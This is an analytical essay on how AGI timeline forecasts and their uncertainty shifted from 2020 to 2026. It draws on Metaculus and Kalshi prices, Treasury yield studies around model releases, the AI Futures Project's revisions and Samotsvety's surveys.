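Forecasters on the main Metaculus question predict when the first general AI system will become publicly known. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a single system must pass a very hard Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. It must also average 90% on the MMLU exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and get 90% on a programming benchmark at the first attempt. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours objects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this definition is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too lenient because it leaves out long projects and original science. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

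| Date of the forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Years from the 25% to the 50% point | Those years divided by the median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 | – | – | – |
| October 2022 | about 2029 | 2039 | about 2074 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2024, after GPT-4o | end of 2026 | mid-2030 | March 2039 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | 2031 | – | 4 | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – | 4 | 0.6 |

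The figures for 2020, 2025 and 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, and those for 2024 from Longterm Wiki. The quartiles for October 2022 are interpolated from an Epoch AI review of timelines from that month, which gave the community's forecast as a 10% chance by 2025, 29% by 2030, 50% by 2039, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100.

Between October 2022 and February 2026, the gap between the 25% and 50% points shrank from about ten years to four. It hardly changed relative to the median wait, as with the researchers' pooled forecasts between 2022 and 2023. The later half of the distribution may have narrowed more. In 2022 the 75% point was roughly 35 years after the median, about twice the median wait. In 2024 it was less than nine years after, about one and a half times the wait. The 2022 figure is very rough because Epoch AI's numbers only place the 75% point between 2050 and 2100.

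Much of the fall could also come from new participants. Epoch AI counted 314 forecasters in October 2022. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) gives a figure of more than 1,900 by June 2026, so at least five in six had joined since. If most of them joined because ChatGPT had impressed them, they would have made the community's date earlier. Stale forecasts have the opposite effect. A forecast of 2045 made in 2021 and never updated keeps the community's date later than current opinion, although Metaculus reduces this effect by giving recent forecasts more weight.

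Only coarse records exist for the individual surprises of 2022 and 2023. Andrews and Farboodi describe forecasts on a separate Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The probability had gone up and down for years, then rose steeply and almost continuously from January to June 2022, when Google introduced PaLM and DeepMind introduced Gato. It rose again after ChatGPT came out, and by autumn 2023 it was consistently above 95%.

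When a forecast is already near 95%, further evidence for the outcome barely moves it. Evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5 raises a 50% forecast to 60%, but a 95% forecast only to 96.6%. A small change at that level therefore doesn't mean that later models surprised people less.

Metaculus also has a question about a weaker form of AGI, which must, among other things, solve SAT mathematics from a picture and explore every room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder reported that the forecast date had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. There were many releases in that period, and a single date doesn't show how the spread of forecasts changed, so we can't tell from either question whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 made the community more certain.

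The o3 announcement of December 2024 had little visible effect on the main question. The median was mid-2030 in the 2024 record and 2031 in early 2025, although the earlier record has no exact date and rounding could hide a shift of several months. By contrast, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath rose from roughly 10% to 50% after o3. The main question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, and people who raised their forecasts for hard mathematics had no particular reason to expect that sooner.

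During 2025 the 25% and 50% points each moved two years later. Much of this shift could reflect the passing of a year without AGI rather than disappointment with AI progress. On a log-normal curve fitted to the early-2025 figures, removing the probability placed on that year moves the median later by between about eight months and almost two years. The exact shift depends on whether "2027" and "2031" both mean the start of the year or both mean the end. The 25% point moves by only about seven to fifteen months, less than the two years observed, so forecasters probably did become somewhat more pessimistic about the near term.

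Forecasts on other questions show some sign of shorter timelines by mid-2026. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated on 26 June 2026, lists yes-or-no forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold that give AGI a 32% chance before 2028, 55% before 2030, 72% before 2035 and 75% before 2037. Together, they put the even-odds date in 2029, four years earlier than the main question's median in February. The definitions differ, though, so this isn't evidence that anyone shortened a forecast by four years. The listed probabilities also have a long late tail, with the median only about three years away but a quarter of the probability after the start of 2037.

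### The results of autumn 2026

Four announcements of mathematical results came within eleven weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI's mathematicians had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

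These dates are too close together for four separate before-and-after comparisons. A window of three weeks on either side of the October refutation starts on 5 October, so it includes OpenAI's announcement of the manuscripts the next day. It also overlaps by more than two weeks with the same window around the Riemann proof, which won't end until mid-December. The event test set out earlier would treat these dates as one event with several surprises.

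Before anyone announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Metaculus community's forecast for one had moved from the 2040s in July to around 2035 just before 20 November, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The September and October results probably account for much of that shift. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so people who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, but "not anything like 2026".

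Some people knew about the proof before the public did. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, four days before the announcement, with him and Claude reaching the more general form of the hypothesis. The Metaculus date shows no sign of a leak. Mowshowitz also reports that when a user asked Claude about the chance of such a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. Claude later recognised that it should have taken the question itself as a sign that someone might already have a proof. A new market contract on an obscure result can likewise be a sign that someone might already have it.

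The clearest market reaction was on Kalshi and concerned another problem, P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that the price for a resolution before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50% in a week. That multiplies the odds by at least 19 and raises $p(1-p)$ from about 0.05 to 0.25, but we can't tell from the price alone whether traders had become less sure or had split into two confident camps.

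About three weeks after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Kalshi price was still only 5%, even though that result bears far more directly on P versus NP than the Riemann hypothesis does, which is about prime numbers. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that P and NP differ, so refuting it removed one reason to think so. Traders may have taken the November proof as evidence of what AI can do in mathematics generally, or the proof may have drawn attention to a neglected market, which Mowshowitz hadn't known about. He thinks 5% was too low and the jump to 50% was an overreaction.

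Other Kalshi prices suggest that traders hadn't worked out a consistent timeline. The contract for a resolution before 2027 stood at 16%, with 37 days left. The contract for a resolution before 2028 stood at 50%, so the two prices implied about a 34% chance of resolution during 2027. Mowshowitz considered the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low to be consistent with these.

Published accounts don't yet give quartiles for the AGI questions before and after any of the four results, and there is no comparable price history for Polymarket. Published prices for the Manifold markets on the Riemann hypothesis date from before the proof, with none from the days after it. Data from these platforms therefore don't yet show whether the autumn's results made people more or less certain about AGI, or brought their forecast dates closer together.

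### Thin trading and disputed outcomes

AI Digest's list shows that prices can be inconsistent when few people trade. It shows an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but only a 78% chance before 2040, which is impossible if both questions use the same definition. A trader could bet 78 cents on AGI before 2040 and 20 cents against AGI before 2039, and at least one bet would pay a dollar. But she might have to wait until 2040 to make two cents, so traders have little reason to correct the prices.

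Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had only a few hundred mana in play. One snapshot from before the proof showed a 75% chance of no proof, and another on Manifold showed 86%. In a market that small, a single trader could cause the whole difference. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, which covered only 2025, had about 190,000 mana in play and stood at 1% that December.

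The terms of these markets affect their prices as much as their size does. The market for 2028 requires peer review, publication in a prestigious journal and acceptance by leading experts. It also has separate options for a proof by AI and a proof by humans and AI together, which traded at 3% and 20% in the 75% snapshot. Alpöge says that he guided the early work and that Claude far outpaced him near the end, so traders could argue about which option should win.

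Computer verification may not settle the matter either. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) responds to the announcement of 20 November, and according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute wants mathematicians to understand and broadly accept the proof before it awards the prize. That could take a while, since Häggström puts the AI's explanation at more than 250,000 pages, although Alpöge expects people to simplify it greatly. A price near 50% may therefore reflect doubt about when a journal or institute will accept a proof rather than about the proof itself, as with the expert panel's Millennium Prize forecasts.

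A price can fall after AI does better than expected. In December 2025, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5%. Because the market depends on who publishes first, Anthropic's success should have pushed that price toward zero. Anyone using the price to measure expected AI progress would have mistaken the November surprise for a setback.

Platforms also differ in how they settle disputes. Polymarket lets holders of a crypto token vote on disputed outcomes, so its prices can partly reflect how traders expect the vote to go. For a study of surprises, the best contracts have outcomes that anyone can check on the day, such as a published benchmark score.

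### Bond yields around model releases

Long-term government bonds avoid some of these problems. Their market is enormous, and they pay out without anyone having to decide whether AGI has arrived. Their yields also depend on what investors expect of the distant future. Interest rates should rise if people think AI will make them much richer or may kill everyone, because either belief gives them less reason to save now. Uncertainty lowers rates, because people who are less sure of their future income tend to save more as a precaution.

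The first tests covered model releases in 2023 and 2024. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year US Treasury bonds fell around these releases, typically by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points). In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. The average fall was again more than ten basis points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

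Many of the releases were close together, with 16 of the 30 dates in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression in which every release within 15 or 30 trading days of a given day has a separate effect on that day's change in yields. To see how often chance would produce similar results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

To judge which releases were good news about AI progress, they checked whether the median on the main Metaculus question moved earlier or later between 15 trading days before a release and 15 after. The p-values in the table are adjusted for the number of bonds they tested.

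| Releases | Number of dates | Change in long-term yields | p-value, 15 days either side | p-value, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | Fell | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | 17 | Fell further | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Metaculus date moved later | 13 | Little change | 0.976 | 0.744 |

Yields also tended to fall further when the Metaculus date moved forward by more. For 20-year Treasuries the rank correlation was 0.59 over the shorter window, but only 0.17 over the longer one.

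A change in the Metaculus median measures surprise only indirectly, because it is a reaction to news. Each release counts as good or bad news however small the change, and the median tends to drift later when time passes without AGI. A release that was exactly as good as expected could therefore fall in the "later" group. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Leaks could explain this, since outside testers had early access to several models, but so could something unrelated to AI.

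The results don't depend on any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when yields could have moved for other reasons. When Andrews and Farboodi left out certain sets of two or three dates, yields still fell after good news, but the falls were no longer statistically significant.

### Why changed uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the falls

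Lower yields could mean that investors had become less certain about future growth and were saving more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of the study, already concluded that this was not the explanation, and the later version sets out the test in detail. It uses forward rates, the interest rates that bond prices imply for a period that starts in the future. For the period from year $k$ to year $h$, their model gives approximately

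$$r_{k,h} = \rho + \delta + \gamma\mu - \frac{\gamma^2}{2}(h-k)\,\sigma^2 + x$$

Here $r_{k,h}$ is the average annual forward rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, and $\delta$ is the yearly chance of an event after which bonds no longer matter, such as extinction or limitless abundance. AI's contribution to annual growth has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The last term, $x$, covers influences other than AI.

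A change in $\delta$ or $\mu$ moves all these forward rates by the same amount. A change in $\sigma^2$ has more effect over longer periods, because the shortfall compounds if AI's contribution to growth is lower than expected every year. Greater uncertainty should therefore lower the longest rates most.

Andrews and Farboodi set $k$ at ten years and compared rates for periods that ended between years 11 and 20. The level of rates fell by more than in almost 99% of the trials with random dates. The slope was at about the 38th percentile, so there was no sign that uncertainty had increased. If lower expected growth explained the whole fall, the average release would have reduced expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. If a lower chance of extinction or abundance explained it, the annual chance would have fallen by 0.098 percentage points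 per release, or about 2.9 points in total. Andrews and Farboodi call these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

The test provides very little evidence about uncertainty in AI timelines. It concerns the size of AI's long-run effect on growth, and the period it covers starts ten years ahead, whereas the Metaculus median for AGI was already less than ten years away. Investors could have become much less sure whether AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2034 without any change in this slope. Averaging over 30 releases could also hide increases in uncertainty after some and decreases after others.

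The model also cannot measure disagreement, because it treats the market as a single investor. Unusual trading volume could be a sign of disagreement, but Andrews and Farboodi found none in Treasuries around either group of releases. Only a tiny share of Treasury trading is likely to concern AI, so even a sharp split among investors over a new AI model could easily leave total volume looking normal.

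### Other explanations for lower yields

It would be odd if impressive new models had led investors to expect less growth, and several economists have proposed other reasons why bond yields might fall. Caleb Maresca suggests that AI shifts wealth toward people who own shares. If people who mainly hold safe bonds expect to lose income, they will save more, and yields can fall even as total growth rises. Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that AI makes wealthy people richer, and that they save much of what they gain, which increases demand for safe assets.

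A third explanation is that AI makes US government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) accept the pattern in yields but doubt that it shows pessimism about growth. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors would accept a lower return for lending to it. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should also fall around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of this kind in five-year default insurance, although five-year yields did fall.

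These explanations also weaken the test of uncertainty, which assumes that one set of beliefs about total consumption determines every bond price. In the first two explanations, bond prices depend on who gains from AI. If either is right, the slope of forward rates may not measure uncertainty about growth at all.

The type of release also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The four companies Andrews and Farboodi studied all had closed flagship models. A sample with more open models could show a smaller average change in yields, because rises would partly offset falls, even if each release had moved the market just as much.

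None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't really bad. Around the 13 releases that pushed the main Metaculus date later, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed the same, with an average increase of 0.5 percentage points. Around the 17 that brought the date forward, it rose seven times and fell once, with an average increase of 1.3 points. Nearly all of these changes came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast got close to 100%. A model can apparently disappoint people who are waiting for a system that also handles robotics, and still make them more confident that human-level AI will arrive before 2040.

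## Forecasters who publish repeated estimates

People who repeatedly publish AI timelines form a panel in which each estimate changes only when the forecaster revises it. A forecasting platform's median, by contrast, can also shift because new people join. Some of these forecasters publish whole probability distributions, which show directly how unsure they are. But the panel is small, and many of its members know each other well.

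### Fifteen forecasters since 2023

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the forecasts of 13 people and two groups, all of whom had published at least two dated forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. The people include Greenblatt, Todd, Cotra, Wildeford, Erdil, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The groups are Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools.

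AGI here means machines that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch applied this definition loosely, so the chart mixes forecasts of automated programming with forecasts of automating nearly all remote work. It also rounded the dates of the forecasts to four points between 2023 and April 2026, and estimated 80% ranges from whatever ranges people had given. The chart is therefore better evidence of which way people moved than of how certain they were.

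Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Amodei, Wildeford, the Metaculus community, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project all moved their dates later, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This agreement is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because it leaves out anyone who considered the same news and kept their date. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved slightly earlier again in the summer, before the mathematical results of the autumn.

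### Two colleagues who still disagree

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked together on the scenario *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table's last row applies the revisions from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. The final column divides Lifland's expected wait for AGI by Kokotajlo's, treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

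| Date of the forecasts | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years | 4.9 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years | 4.0 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years | 4.2 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years | 3.0 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years | 1.9 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years | 2.1 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | 4 years | 1.8 |
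| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | 4 years | 2.2 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts converged until 2025, mainly because Lifland, the more sceptical of the two, moved his. In July 2022 he brought his date forward by ten years after badly underestimating AI's progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He thinks GPT-4 probably contributed to his next revision, and that higher scores than he expected on RE-Bench probably contributed to a later one. The same surprises gave Kokotajlo much less reason to move, because he already expected AGI within a few years. His median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, through the release of GPT-4.

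Their April 2026 revisions show that forecasts can move in the same direction without disagreement shrinking. Both dates moved earlier by about the same amount, so the gap stayed at four years while the ratio of the waits until those dates rose. A reader of the summer update by Lifland and colleagues complained that the two forecasts had not come closer together even though Kokotajlo's median was now less than two and a half years away. The reader added that they had been diverging for a couple of years when measured by the ratio. The table supports this only from about April 2025, because the ratio had fallen sharply before then.

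Lifland replied that the ratio exaggerates differences between short waits. If one forecaster expected AGI in a day and another in ten days, they would have much the same reasons to act. He thought the gap in years was misleading too, because one year matters more when AGI is close. He wanted a measure somewhere between the two. He agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning.

Many of these forecasters' revisions had little to do with capability surprises. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains why a new model, using Lifland's median settings, predicted a superhuman coder five years later than one version of the old model. About two years of the difference came from expecting AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Another two came from changes to how the model handled computing power and staff, and the remaining year came from other revised settings.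 Only 0.6 years of the total reflected slower progress than expected on METR's 80% time horizon.

The April 2026 revisions were closer to a reaction to surprising evidence. Both men had assumed that METR's time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, and new results led Kokotajlo to change this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the length of the tasks he thought AI would need to handle to fully automate coding, from three years of a person's work to one.

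### Whether earlier dates came with narrower ranges

Most of the published history consists of medians, and a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked the project to plot how the whole distributions had changed. Lifland has given other points on his distribution at three dates:

| Date and milestone | Early point | Median | Late point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, transformative AI | just over 10% by 2036 | 2060 | about 67% by 2100 |
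| July 2022, AGI | about 20% by 2036 | about 2050 | none, but a "fat right tail" |
| December 2025, full automation of an AI company's coding | 10% by mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 90% by 2085 |

The distance from his 10% point to his median shrank from about 24 years in 2021 to 5 years in 2025, but it grew as a share of the wait until his median. His 10% point was 15 years away in 2021, nearly two-fifths of the way to his median, and a year and a half away in 2025, less than a quarter of the way. In 2025 his 90% point was still more than 50 years after his median. The comparison is rough because automated coding is an easier milestone than transformative AI, but it suggests that the early end of his range moved closer without his becoming more certain in proportional terms.

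These distributions have long tails toward later years, so the most likely single year comes before the median. *AI 2027* depicted the year its authors considered most likely, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028. In early 2026, several newspapers compared the earlier most likely year with his new median, which made his revision look larger than it was.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo adopted the new model's median but widened its range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. The wider range doesn't show that he had become less certain over time, because he widened the model's range rather than his own earlier one.

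One commenter has quoted much wider 80% ranges from January 2026 for artificial superintelligence, which the project defines as AI far beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's range is 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's is 2028 to 2165. Lifland's is compatible with his 90% date of 2085 for automated coding, since superintelligence should come later. Kokotajlo's is hard to reconcile with the 94% chance of AGI by 2050 that he gave a few weeks earlier. The range leaves a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2195, so the two forecasts together imply at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and then takes at least 145 years to become superintelligent. Yet he expected faster progress after automated coding than the model predicted. The quoted range may be the model's raw output, which the project reports separately from its authors' own views.

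By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had three methods of estimating when automated coding would arrive, based on METR's time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. They gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the settings for all three, and they share much of the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. A new co-author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was overconfident. He reduced its 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%.

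The forecasters also decided to start assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Leaving out delays such as regulation could shorten the late tail of their forecasts even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. Some of them were already doing this, so the effect may be small.

A member of the AI Futures Project had earlier predicted that a year of new evidence would, on average, reduce their uncertainty. But it could easily increase their uncertainty if AGI came to look further away, because the probability would then spread over more years. In the summer of 2026, the project was more confident after its dates had moved earlier, which fits that prediction, though it is only one case.

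### What the reversals suggest about overreaction

Lifland's median moved earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier twice, so it changed direction only twice in nine moves. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, he would have changed direction two or fewer times about 14% of the time. A forecaster who overreacts must later come back, so his moves later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 look like overreaction when taken alone. The long runs in his full record suggest, if anything, that he reacted too slowly, but nine moves are too few to tell.

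Some of the movement in 2025 would also have happened without any news. Suppose that at the start of that year Kokotajlo's median wait for AGI was two and a half years, with an 80% range from about eight months to nine years. A year without AGI would then have moved his median date about eight months later. It actually moved almost three and a half years later, so he did become more pessimistic, but by less than the change in date suggests.

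As in the economists' panels, random variation in people's answers can also look like overreaction. In the comments on the April update, another forecaster first gave dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then went through his numbers more carefully and moved to somewhat later ones. He said his views weren't very stable on reflection.

The 2026 reversal is also closer to one event than to a dozen independent ones, because many of the forecasters were reacting to the same coding results. Nobody can yet apply the economists' overreaction test to AGI forecasts, because it requires a known outcome.

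### Samotsvety before and after ChatGPT

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong records, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. It published AGI forecasts a few months before ChatGPT's release and again seven weeks after it. In the first round (Samotsvety, 2022), 11 members together gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. In the second (Samotsvety, 2023), eight members each gave a date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and these dates averaged 2041. Their average chance of AGI by 2100 was 81%.

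They attributed the change to spending more time thinking about the arguments, using the latest AI systems more, and seeing new products and investment. They also gave less weight to general statistical rules, such as estimating the chance of AGI from how long people have tried without success. But the definition of AGI changed too. In 2022 it meant an economic transformation comparable to having cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, and in 2023 it meant passing a demanding Turing test.

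The early part of the distribution moved most. Between the two rounds, the odds of AGI by late 2042 roughly doubled, while the odds of AGI by 2100 rose by about 60%. (The 2023 figure for 2042 is interpolated.)

Whether the members came closer together depends on the measure. Their probabilities for 2100 ranged from 45% to 80% in 2022 and from 67% to 93% in 2023, so the gap shrank from 35 to 26 percentage points. But the highest forecaster's odds rose from about 5 times the lowest forecaster's to 6.5 times. For 2042, the range narrowed from 10–70% to roughly 36–64%. Most of the same people took part in both rounds, but the second round had three fewer forecasters, so the absence of one sceptic could explain much of that narrowing.

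The 2023 round is unusually valuable because it includes each member's own distribution:

| | Earliest answer | Middle of the eight answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AGI by | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
| 50% chance of AGI by | 2034 | 2038 | 2060 |
| 90% chance of AGI by | 2075 | about 2225 | never |

Two Samotsvety members never reached a 90% probability of AGI, because they thought other catastrophes might prevent it altogether. The members' median dates spanned 26 years, but a typical member's 80% range covered about 200 years. Individual uncertainty accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total variance, measured on a log scale over the early half of each distribution, compared with about half for AI Impacts' HLMI question and for the expert panel. Samotsvety's members met to discuss their predictions, which may have brought their dates closer together.

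Samotsvety also reports an "80% CI" of 2030 to 2053 for the 50% date. This interval comes from the spread of the eight members' medians, so it measures their disagreement rather than the group's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The typical member's own range was almost nine times as wide.

Samotsvety doesn't appear to have published a later round. An 80,000 Hours review that includes Metaculus figures from February 2026 still uses the group's 2023 forecast. These individual ranges therefore can't show how GPT-4 or anything since has affected the group's uncertainty.

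### Fifty-nine medians and one person's range

The same confusion arose over a survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026. Before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, the organisers asked attendees when AGI would arrive, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. AGI here meant machines that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036.

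One commenter argued that the survey understated the variation in timelines, citing forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland with ranges of more than a century. Another replied that these were different kinds of distribution. The survey's range of 2031 to 2036 shows how much the respondents' median dates differed, while Kokotajlo's range shows his own uncertainty. The comparison also mixed a middle 50% range with a middle 80% range, and forecasts of AGI with forecasts of superintelligence.

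A fairer comparison uses the 48 survey respondents who also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI. The median 25% date was 2030 and the median 50% date was 2033, so a typical respondent's own two dates were about three years apart. Across respondents, the 25th percentile of the 50% dates was 2031, two years before the median. If these gaps are proportional to the full spreads, individual uncertainty made up about 70% of the total variance. The respondents were less certain than their fairly close agreement suggests.

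### Selection and mutual influence

People who think AGI is many decades away have less reason to become AI safety leaders or attend such a summit, so the survey probably understates disagreement among experts in general. Forecasters who regularly publish AGI dates have also chosen to spend a lot of time on the subject. In 2022, Samotsvety tried to check for one kind of selection by separating out the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. The five gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years, against 32% for the whole group, and a 77% chance by 2100, against 73%, but the sample is too small for either difference to mean much.

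Forecasters also influence one another directly. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic had developed. That August he moved it to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt. Lifland thinks he moved his own estimate to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Lifland also belongs to Samotsvety and helped run AI Digest's survey, so even the separate series have people in common.

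If the revisions of fifteen forecasters who publish repeated estimates have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as the revisions of two independent forecasters. When the forecasters' estimates converge, it may be because some of them persuaded the others.
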